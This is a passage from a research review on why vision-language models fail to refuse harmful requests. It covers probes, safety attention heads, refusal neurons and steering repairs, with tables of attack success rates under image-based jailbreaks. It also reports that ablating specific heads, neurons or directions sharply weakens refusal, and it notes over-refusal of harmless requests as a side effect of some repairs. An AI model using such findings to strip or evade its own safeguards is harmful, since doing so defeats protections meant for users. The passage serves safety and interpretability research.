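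The evidence that the model recognizes harm is weaker. In the late layers, the final token's hidden state has to differ depending on whether the answer will begin "I'm sorry" or "To do this". A probe could therefore separate refused from answered requests by detecting the coming words, even if the model represented nothing about harm.

The separation between harmless requests and answered harmful ones is more informative, because the model answers both. However, the harmless examples came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, so the two groups also differ in their pictures, their wording and the kind of answer they call for. A question about what a man is holding leads to a description, while a request for instructions leads to a list of steps, and a probe could detect that difference. A fairer comparison would use harmless requests for instructions,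 with wording and images similar to those in the harmful requests.

Even if a probe detects harm, the model may not use that information to decide whether to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless text in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Harm is a common subject in ordinary text, so a model can learn to represent it without learning to refuse.

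Other experiments on language models support the idea that a model can recognize a harmful prompt and still fail to refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip layers to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received harmful answers even though a probe classified their hidden states at layer 20 as harmful. In one example, skipping the next layer was enough to produce a harmful answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that the middle layers of two Llama models remained substantially active along the refusal direction even when a text attack succeeded. These results make the failure that Wei and colleagues propose plausible, but they don't show that it is what happens when someone adds an image.

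### Warnings that come late

Wei and colleagues also point out that many harmful answers contain safety warnings. In one example, LLaVA gives instructions for breaking into someone's device and then adds that hacking is illegal. This is informed compliance, and the warning is hard to explain if the model never recognised the harm.

It is less clear how often this happens. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as containing a warning if it included any phrase from a list. The list contains "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless advice. The count probably includes many answers that show no awareness of harm.

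A model may also express caution only late in its answer. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked at where expressions of refusal or caution appeared in answers to harmful requests. As they allowed the models to write longer answers, these expressions became concentrated near the end. They call this delayed safety awareness and offer two reasons for it. First, once a model has begun a harmful answer, its training to predict plausible text makes it more likely to continue. Second, as the model describes the picture, it turns visual information into words, in which it may recognise harm more easily.

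If the second reason is correct, a late warning is poor evidence that the model detected the harm before it started to answer, because it may have detected the harm only in its own text. This objection is weaker for the requests used by Wei and colleagues, which already state the harm in words. But a late warning could also be a habit, since assistants often end risky advice with a disclaimer. Comparing where warnings appear in harmful answers and in harmless advice, such as advice about electrical repairs, would help to separate habit from delayed detection.

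*HARC* proposes that text models may similarly continue to recognize harm while writing an answer, even after an attack has suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt. It therefore measures the harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in the answer as well as in the prompt.

Tang and colleagues designed their repair to account for the delay. After every 16 tokens of an answer, a small classifier reads the model's last-layer hidden state. If it estimates at least a 90 percent chance that the answer is harmful, the system inserts four learned vectors after the text written so far. During training, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a harmful answer and adjusted these vectors until it continued with a refusal. They also trained the vectors on harmless answers so that the model would continue those normally.

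The repair reduced the average success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 76.05 to 3.22 percent across three benchmarks. On images with optimised pixel changes, the rate fell from 94.17 to 3.59 percent. The repair slowed the model by about 10 percent and left its MM-Vet score almost unchanged. Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-Vet score fell more, from 59.0 to 55.8.

The classifier also produced false alarms. Its published precision and recall imply that, in a test with LLaVA on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, it flagged about 394 of the harmful prompts and 55 of the harmless ones. But an insertion doesn't always lead to a refusal. After the repair, LLaVA refused only 1.83 percent of ordinary MM-Vet questions, up from 0.46 percent.

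Tang and colleagues describe the effect as reactivating the model's safety awareness. But the vectors were trained for thousands of steps on harmful beginnings followed by refusals, and this training could also have taught the system a new response. The results show that a model can still recover after a harmful beginning, which is useful either way.

### When safe and unsafe images both point to refusal

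D'Incà and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models. They took refusal directions from text instructions and measured how the final token's hidden state projected onto them when the model received safe or unsafe images to describe. The hidden states for both kinds of image projected towards refusal, most strongly in Gemma 3 4B. If images simply made everything look safer, both should have moved away from it. Amplifying the projection at one early layer of Gemma 3 4B made it refuse 96.4 percent of safe images.

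The researchers reasoned that the hidden state contained a large component common to all images, which hid a smaller difference between safe and unsafe ones. They estimated this component by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images with no meaningful content. After they subtracted the average, the hidden states for unsafe images pointed towards refusal and those for safe images pointed away from it.

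Suppose a safe image has a projection of 8 on the refusal direction, an unsafe one has 10, and meaningless images average 9. The raw values all look like refusals, but subtracting the meaningless-image average gives −1 for the safe image and +1 for the unsafe one.

Their method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), uses this corrected value to decide when to steer. With **r̂** as the refusal direction scaled to length one and **μ** as the average for meaningless images, the rule at the chosen layer is

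$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{h} + \rho\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} & \text{if } (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} > 0,\\ \mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The step length ρ is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of two averages, one for text the model accepted and one for text it refused. This keeps the intervention from pushing the state too far from what the model normally produces. Setting up MARS requires no harmful images.

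D'Incà and colleagues tested it by asking five models to describe images from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The refusal rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Unsafe images, unmodified | Unsafe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
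| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

These models rarely refused to describe unsafe images, although they evidently had information that distinguished many of them from safe ones. They seem to have recognized the harm, which here came from the image alone. However, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, describing a picture may do no harm, so the low refusal rates in unmodified models may reflect a reasonable policy about captions.

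HADES, where the user asks for instructions, is a better test. With openly harmful text, Qwen3-VL 8B refused 94.7 percent of requests. When D'Incà and colleagues replaced the text with a neutral query about the activity in the image, it refused 62.0 percent, and MARS raised this to 98.3 percent. But a separate safety classifier rated 92.0 percent of the unmodified model's responses to the neutral query as safe, so most of the non-refusals were apparently harmless and may have been deflections. Molmo2 did worse, refusing 17.2 percent of the neutral queries and giving safe responses to only 41.0 percent.

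Evidence from video also suggests that missing the harm is not the only reason models fail to refuse. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested whether six models could identify the harmful intent conveyed by 300 videos. Of the 1,800 responses, 89.94 percent at least partly matched the reference explanation, and the lowest rate for any model was 82.33 percent. The models could therefore usually recognise the intent when asked to identify it, but they may not recognise it while answering another question.

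### Why the direction of the shift differs

Zou and colleagues found that images move hidden states towards the safe side, while D'Incà and colleagues found that image inputs fall on the refusal side. They disagree partly because they made different comparisons.

Three different descriptions of how a model responds to harmful images can all be true at once. Suppose harmless text projects to 2 on the refusal direction and harmful text to 7, with a midpoint of 4.5. A harmful image projects to 6 and its caption to 8, so replacing the caption with the image moves the request 2 units towards the harmless side. The image is still above the midpoint, on the refusal side. If a safe image projects to 5, it is also above the midpoint, but subtracting 5.5, the average for meaningless images, separates the two by leaving the harmful image at 0.5 and the safe one at -0.5.

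The reference point can't explain everything, because Zou and colleagues also found most harmful image inputs on the safe side of a boundary learned from text. They also used different data, comparing requests with images against the same requests with captions, whereas D'Incà and colleagues compared requests to describe an image against short text instructions. Some of the common component that D'Incà and colleagues found may come from the request for a description and not from the image.

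Training matters too. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured refusal of harmful text with and without a blank image. It also tested a version in which positions after the image could not attend to the visual tokens. The refusal rates for three of its models, in percent, were:

| Model | Text alone | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
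| MiMo-VL | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA, Clean version | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA, Mixed version | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

The same blank image made one version of LLaVA refuse far less often and the other refuse more often. Blocking attention to the visual tokens reversed most or all of the drop in refusals in the first two models, so the image affected refusal through information that passed from those tokens to later positions.

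A blank picture contains no harm, and the harmful text is the same with or without it. The drop in refusals could fit either diagnosis, because the image might make the text look safer to the model or might interfere only with refusal. The refusal direction also doesn't account for every case. In three of five models, the projection onto it at the final token moved the same way as the refusal rate, but in Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, the image changed the refusal rate without moving the projection.

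### Comparing the repairs

Wei and colleagues tested several repairs on LLaVA-1.5-7B under the same conditions. The repairs included CMRM, which tries to cancel the whole shift an image causes, and two methods that don't change the hidden states. AdaShield adds a written instruction to check the input for harm, and ECSO replaces the image with a caption. The first three columns of numbers give the attack success rates in percent for openly harmful text with combined images (lower is better). The last three measure ordinary ability (higher is better).

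| Repair | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1,292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1,505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

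JRS-Rem had the lowest attack success rate on all three sets and barely reduced the model's ordinary ability. CMRM reduced that ability the most, which makes sense because it changes the hidden state in every direction where the image and text runs differ, including those that carry useful visual information.

The comparison comes from the JRS-Rem paper, and some of its conditions favoured that method. JRS-Rem used a jailbreak direction estimated from HADES, while ShiftDC used one from MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark on which ShiftDC did much better. The choice of dataset wasn't decisive, though, because JRS-Rem still reached 13.2 percent on HADES with a direction estimated from MM-SafetyBench.

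Openly harmful text probably helped JRS-Rem more, because the method resets the projection on the jailbreak direction to its value in the text-only run, where the model would often refuse such text. When Wei and colleagues moved the harm into the images, the attack success rate on HADES was 67.0 percent without a repair, 60.4 with ShiftDC, 52.6 with CMRM and 35.3 with JRS-Rem. AdaShield, which only adds an instruction, did about as well as JRS-Rem, at 35.2 percent.

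The effect of these repairs on general performance is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC left LLaVA's total on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, practically unchanged, while Wei and colleagues measured a loss of about 10 percent. Wei and colleagues also found that CMRM lowered the ScienceQA score by 18.8 points, compared with about two in the original study. The implementation evidently matters, so an auditor would have to measure the loss on the system that will use the repair.

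MARS wasn't part of this comparison. In its own tests, it left scores on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images, almost unchanged for four models, but Qwen3.5 9B's score fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. The three ability tests in the table barely test for over-refusal, because they mainly contain ordinary questions about pictures, science and text. A repaired model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

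Newer models need less repair when the text is openly harmful. JRS-Rem reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B on HADES from 2.4 to 0.9 percent, but it also lowered the model's ScienceQA score by 1.5 points. Li and colleagues found that refusal in current models depends mainly on the text, so the harder cases are those where the text looks innocent.

JRS-Rem removes a direction computed from the difference between answered and refused requests. Removing it should increase refusals whatever caused the failure, so the method's success doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm. When Arditi and colleagues used a refusal direction to make a text model refuse a question about yoga, the model had not recognised any harm in it. Likewise, ShiftDC's poor result on HADES doesn't disprove the diagnosis by Zou and colleagues, because their safety direction may be a poor estimate of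 the feature that LLaVA uses.

The results with harm only in the images more strongly suggest that the model detects the harm. The text in these cases is innocent, so JRS-Rem can't be carrying over a refusal of harmful words from the text-only run. If the model refuses with JRS-Rem applied, the harm may have reached the hidden state through the image. But JRS-Rem might also make the model refuse vague requests such as "how to perform this activity" with any picture attached. Wei and colleagues could rule this out by running the same text with harmless pictures.

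A more direct test would measure recognition and refusal separately after each repair, using pictures that people can reliably identify as harmful, each matched with a harmless one. To measure recognition, researchers could ask the model whether the request might cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with text. If a repair restored refusals but left these judgements unchanged, the model had probably recognised the harm already. If the judgements also improved, the image had probably distorted them. Activation patching between the matched pictures could show at which layer the harm stops influencing the answer.

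## Which parts of the network produce refusals, and do images reach them?

Researchers can find a direction in the hidden state that controls refusal without knowing which parts of the network write to it. To find those parts, they switch off small components of the language backbone and count how many refusals disappear. If refusals depend on the same components for text and images, safety training on text could protect against both.

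Each layer of the backbone changes a hidden state **x** in two steps. Attention heads add information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, processes each position by itself:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{x}'' = \mathbf{x}' + \mathbf{m}.$$

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Neuron *i* computes a single number *n*ᵢ from the hidden state and adds that multiple of a fixed output vector **w**ᵢ, so

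$$\mathbf{m} = \sum_i n_i\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

Suppose **w**ᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction in the two-number example from the start. If *n*ᵢ = 2, the neuron adds (1.2, 1.6) and moves the state 2 units towards refusal. Real neurons rarely align this closely with one behaviour.

### Attention heads that separate harmful inputs

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, all from 2023. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the first word of the answer and trained a separate linear probe on each. They took harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harm is in the image, and added harmless ones.

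Probes trained on a tenth of the data were over 80 percent accurate for more than half of the heads, so high accuracy alone didn't single out any part of the network. Zheng and colleagues then cut the training data to 0.1 percent, or about two examples. A probe can learn from so few examples only if the head's output differs between harmful and harmless inputs by much more than it varies for other reasons. Probes on a small group of heads still consistently passed 80 percent across 20 random choices of examples. The researchers named these "safety heads."

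Switching off 32 safety heads lowered the refusal rate by 15 percent and left the MM-Vet score for general ability almost unchanged. Switching off 32 random heads instead made the model give irrelevant answers. In a separate search using images with optimised pixel changes, switching off 64 heads raised the attack success rate from 65.1 to 93.4 percent, while the MM-Vet score fell only from 30.8 to 29.3. These heads evidently contribute to refusal, but it's less clear what they detect.

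A probe on LLaVA's vision encoder alone could classify the MM-SafetyBench inputs with up to 94 percent accuracy. The images in the two groups therefore differed before the backbone processed them, but the difference could have been in harmfulness or merely in the style of the generated images. VLGuard is a harder test because a harmless picture can come with either a safe or an unsafe instruction. On VLGuard, the encoder probe performed at chance, while a classifier on the safety heads was 98.4 percent accurate. When Zheng and colleagues instead used MM-SafetyBench to find the heads and train the classifier, it was still 88.6 percent accurate on VLGuard. This makes it unlikely that the heads detect only the style of one dataset.

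In the same study, LLaVA had fewer safety heads when harmful requests came with images than when they came as text alone. It had more after further safety training, which raised its refusal rate from 41.92 to 81.28 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that images weaken refusals because adding vision breaks some of the model's "shields". However, their count depends on how easily a probe can learn from two examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is harder when a picture conveys the harm than when words state it. The heads may be intact but receive a less distinct signal.

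### Why early heads might be a problem

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) selected attention heads by their influence instead of by what a probe could read from them. They adapted Zhou and colleagues' measure for text models. A head scores highly if disabling it rotates the final layer's hidden states by a large angle. They scored heads on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused, and excluded those that also ranked highly on 100 ordinary questions about photographs.

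The remaining heads were mostly in early layers. Disabling the top five raised the attack success rate by an average of 47 percent, including rises of 59 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 percent in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The models had previously refused all of the requests tested, so the rate could only go up. Damage to an early layer also affects every later one, so disabling five other early heads would be a useful comparison. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that in text models that reason before answering, the most influential refusal heads were also in the lower layers, and that removing them weakened refusal more than removing random heads.

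Wang and colleagues also plotted the final token's hidden state at several depths. Harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in the early layers, separated in the middle and overlapped again near the end. The researchers conclude that a VLM checks an input for safety before it has properly understood it.

The repair uses representations from the middle layers to adjust the early ones, and it reduced attack success by an average of 97 percent. But it also includes a probe trained to detect harm at the last layer, so its success only weakly supports the diagnosis. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a difference that exists in thousands of dimensions. In text models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that attention in the early layers already made harmful and harmless requests easier for a probe to separate. Rather than deciding prematurely, the early heads may therefore begin a process of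 recognition that later layers continue.

### A search neuron by neuron

Li and colleagues looked for smaller units in the ten VLMs whose refusal rates they had measured. They defined a neuron as any single number inside an MLP or in the combined output of a layer's attention heads. This gave about a million candidates per model, too many to test one by one.

To narrow the list of neurons, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, and kept neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two groups. They labelled requests by the model's behaviour to avoid selecting neurons that merely respond to topics such as weapons. This only partly solves the problem, because the refused requests were still about more dangerous topics than the answered ones.

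The next step tested whether a neuron affects refusal. The researchers replaced its value with its average over harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal. Since almost any change to a network shifts its output slightly, they did the same with 300 control neurons. If Δ is a candidate's average effect on 250 harmful requests, its score is

$$Z = \frac{\Delta - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

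where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' effects. Suppose the controls lower the refusal probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A candidate that lowers it by 0.011 scores 5 and is very unlikely to be another ordinary neuron. Li and colleagues also corrected for the number of neurons tested.

A single pass would still miss many neurons because of self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for a disabled part. For example, two neurons can both push towards refusal, but the second may be inactive as long as the first is active. Testing the second neuron alone then shows no effect, because the first still triggers the refusal. The researchers therefore kept the confirmed neurons neutralised and repeated the search twice.

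In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, so few seemed to be left to find. In Gemma-4-31B, they found 64, 29 and 30, which suggests that a fourth round would have found more. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the final total.

### Many text neurons, few visual ones

The researchers ran this search once with 900 harmful text requests and once with 2,417 harmful pictures, each paired with the same neutral query. They then neutralised each set of neurons and measured refusals on different data. The table shows changes in percentage points. The columns for harmful text average over all eight image conditions, and the columns for harmful scenes use the neutral query.

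| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful text, text neurons off | Harmful text, visual neurons off | Harmful scene, text neurons off | Harmful scene, visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
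| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |

Neutralising the text neurons, which make up roughly 0.01 percent of each model's neurons, lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average. Refusals changed by about 1 point when the researchers neutralised the visual neurons instead. The models remained otherwise capable without the text neurons, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad text exam, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

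Results varied widely around the average. In Qwen3-VL-2B, neutralising 48 neurons cut the refusal rate on harmful text by 87 points, from a starting rate of 93%. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutralising 100 neurons cut it by only 8 points, from 98%. The search evidently found most of the mechanism in the first model and little of it in the second. The effects also depended on the test. On 200 text requests from Do-Not-Answer, another collection of harmful questions, refusals fell by 2 to 21 points.

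Some text neurons may control how a refusal is worded rather than whether the model refuses. On Do-Not-Answer, neutralising Gemma-4-31B's text neurons reduced the share of answers with stock refusal phrases by 23.5 percentage points, but the refusal rate fell by only 2 points when GPT-4o judged the content. Gemma mostly still refused, but in different words. On the harmful requests in the main test, the two measures fell by almost the same amount for Gemma, so the same neurons seem to affect the decision for some requests and only the wording for others.

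The visual neurons do affect some refusals. Neutralising them lowered refusals by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the collection used to find them. The 40-point fall, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, came from a single neuron, but neutralising it had no effect on the separate test pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the original collection, where 82.5 percent of the pictures came from one source, BeaverTails-V.

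A count of zero neurons can also mean different things. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7 percent of the detection pictures, so there were few refusals to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90 percent of them, yet no neuron passed the test. Gemma is therefore the best evidence that refusals of harmful pictures can depend on many neurons, each with a small effect.

### Pictures that reach the text neurons

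The columns for harmful scenes are the most direct evidence on whether images reach the mechanism that text training built. Neutralising the text neurons lowered refusals of these scenes by about 20 points on average, from 65 percent. The query was harmless, so the signal to refuse must have come from the picture, and part of it passed through neurons that the researchers had found with text alone. In Qwen3.5-9B, these neurons mattered more for harmful scenes than for harmful text.

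The shared neurons may not recognise harm in both text and images. Every refusal needs words, so a neuron that helps to start an apology would affect refusals of both. On average, refusal rates fell by about 30 percent of their original level for scenes and 47 percent for harmful text. Most refusals of scenes therefore remained, and their source is unknown.

There is other evidence against two fully separate systems. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found that safety verdicts based on text and image evidence share a direction and most of their influential heads. D'Incà and colleagues also applied MARS, which uses directions derived from text, to video, where it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate under attack by 59.4 points.

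In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on image requests in Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models Li and colleagues tested. Using requests in ten languages, they selected neurons that were highly active on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Masking these neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.71 to 51.23 percent when the harm came mainly from the image, and from 19.57 to 58.44 percent when it came mainly from the text. Masking random neurons from the same layers had a much smaller effect. The neurons for the two kinds of request overlapped moderately.

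The number of neurons probably explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues selected up to 3 percent of the neurons in every MLP, whereas Li and colleagues neutralised three visual neurons in the same model. If refusals of images depend on small contributions from many neurons, masking many neurons will disrupt them, but a search for individually powerful neurons will find almost nothing. Shi and colleagues' comparison with random neurons is evidence that their set as a whole matters for safety, but they did not test each neuron separately, so the set may contain many that have nothing to do with safety.

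### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues make a further claim, that about five directions in the hidden state capture text safety while visual safety needs at least 50. They ranked directions by how well they separated harmful from harmless inputs, removed the top *k* at one layer, and counted stock refusal phrases. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, were:

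| Directions removed | Text, ranked | Text, random | Images, ranked | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −33 | −7 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The drop in refusals of harmful text levels off after five directions are removed, but at only 5 to 7 points. Neutralising the text neurons in the same model had lowered these refusals by 72 points, so the directions miss most of the mechanism, and the plateau is too low to show how many directions text safety needs. Removing 500 directions lowered refusals by 27 points, but by then the model could barely predict ordinary text.

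Removing a single direction had a far larger effect in the text models that Arditi and colleagues studied, possibly because they removed it at every layer. When researchers remove directions at only one layer, later layers can probably restore some of the lost information.

The image results are also less clear than they look from the headline numbers. Removing 50 ranked directions had a larger effect than removing one, but the effect of removing random directions also grew between one and 50. Subtracting the random effect leaves a fall of 25 points for one direction, 22 for five, 28 for 50 and 27 for 100. Li and colleagues emphasise the increase from 22 to 28, but removing a single direction already produced a fall of 25. In this model, refusal of images seems to depend heavily on one direction, with at most a small contribution from the next 49.

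The drop in image refusals grew more in three other models when 50 directions were used instead of five: from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in the 8B version and from 13 to 22 in the 32B version. Random directions were tested only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so general damage may again explain some of this growth. The text effects in these three models were also small, at 7 to 9 points with 50 directions. Five text directions had a large effect only in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where the effect was 48 points and rose to just 52 with 50 directions. GLM is the only model that clearly supports the claim about text, but it refused too few images for a comparison.

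Li and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only the backbone, so they would have missed a safety signal in the vision encoder or the projector. They did not study how several neurons interact, and they relied on one judge model for most results. They also can't distinguish the complexity of visual safety from that of vision in general. Harmful photographs differ from harmless ones in setting, lighting and objects, so a method that compares the two groups may need many directions to describe these differences even if the model's judgement of harm is simple. They call visual safety "diffuse" because it is not concentrated in a few neurons, but the mechanism could still be strong.

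### Do heads detect harm and MLPs refuse?

Studies of attention heads mostly point to early layers, while the text neurons were concentrated in MLPs in the middle of the network. Both findings would make sense if attention heads first collected evidence of harm and MLPs later turned it into a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026) tested this idea in text-only language models by comparing 18 models before and after post-training.

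The study measures the evidence for refusal in a hidden state with a version of the logit lens. If *z*ᵥ(**h**) is the score that the lens gives to word *v*, then

$$E(\mathbf{h}) = \log \sum_{v \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_v(\mathbf{h})} - \log \sum_{v \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_v(\mathbf{h})}.$$

The contribution of an attention step or an MLP is the change in *E* from just before it to just after. If *E* is −1 before an MLP and 2 after it, the MLP added 3 units of refusal evidence. To find contributions specific to harm, the researchers subtracted the average contribution for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

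Probes detected harm more easily in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, especially in early layers. After post-training, MLPs contributed more evidence for refusal than attention did in all 18 models, mostly near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal before post-training and 64 percent after it. The base models already represented harm, and post-training did not consistently make harm easier to detect, so post-training seems mainly to have strengthened the signal for refusal.

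To test whether the two steps are connected, the researchers copied attention outputs from a harmful request into the run for a harmless one. They then repeated the copying but restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs. Out of 100 harmless requests, the number each model refused was:

| Model, without reasoning | Unmodified | Attention copied | Attention copied, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
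| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the attention outputs carried a signal that caused refusals, and most of its effect passed through the later MLPs. Restoring later attention outputs removed much less of the effect on refusal evidence. In Gemma4-12B, however, restoring a random set of later MLPs worked nearly as well as restoring the selected ones, so the experiment doesn't identify a specific group of MLPs. Qwen3.5-9B did not follow the pattern at all. Neutralising text neurons also had the least effect on refusals of harmful text in this model, so its refusals may depend on a mechanism too redundant for either method to find.

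The division of labour is probably not strict. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two roles that different attention heads in a text model may have, recognising harm and carrying out a refusal. To tell them apart, it adjusts each safety head while the model answers a reversed question like those Zhao and colleagues used, where an accepting answer means the request is harmful. If adjusting a head changes the model's judgement, that head probably encodes harm.

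The neuron-level findings also differ in depth, with the text neurons in VLMs mostly in middle layers and the strongest writing towards refusal in text models in late layers. The measure *E* may explain this difference because it scores how directly an output favours refusal words. A neuron in a middle layer can cause a refusal by activating later neurons, without favouring those words itself.

### Separate corrections for text and images

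In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. When they blocked groups of layers in turn, the attack success rate rose most for layers near the middle, so these layers must normally help the model refuse.

In LLaVA-OneVision's middle layers, completely removing the MLPs' contribution raised the attack success rate much more than making attention weight all positions equally did. This agrees with the finding that MLPs produce refusals, but the MLP intervention was more severe because attention was left running. In the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, the same experiment on Qwen2.5-VL shows only small differences.

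Fu and colleagues then built a repair for the MLP outputs in these layers. It looks for directions **u** along which the outputs vary much more for attacks than for harmless inputs:

$$\lambda(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top} C_{\text{attack}}\, \mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}^{\top} C_{\text{harmless}}\, \mathbf{u}},$$

where each *C* is a covariance matrix. If the variance along **u** is 8 for attacks and 2 for harmless inputs, then λ = 4. Because the calculation first subtracts each group's average, it ignores the difference of means that defines a refusal direction. The repair removes the directions with the largest λ and adds back part of a typical harmless output. It does this separately with directions computed from text tokens and from visual tokens, then combines the results.

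The attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL, in percent, show what each set of directions contributes:

| Directions removed | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Optimised images, toxic text | Optimised images, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Random | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
| Text only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Visual only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
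| Both | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

The text directions helped more on JailBreakV, which includes many attacks written for text models. The visual directions helped more on MM-SafetyBench and on images optimised to elicit toxic text. Using both sets of directions worked best on every test. The backbone therefore contains information about visual attacks that a correction based on text alone misses.

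That information may not concern harm. The researchers computed the directions partly from optimised images, and the unusual pixel patterns in those images could make the MLP outputs vary in characteristic ways regardless of the request. If so, removing those directions would undo the attack without improving the model's recognition of dangerous scenes.

The repair uses 256 directions, far more than the five or 50 in the study by Li and colleagues. But the researchers behind the repair chose 256 as a setting, so it isn't evidence that visual safety needs that many. The repair also raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 15.1 to 21.9 percent on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

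## Where are hazards lost when image and request are each harmless?

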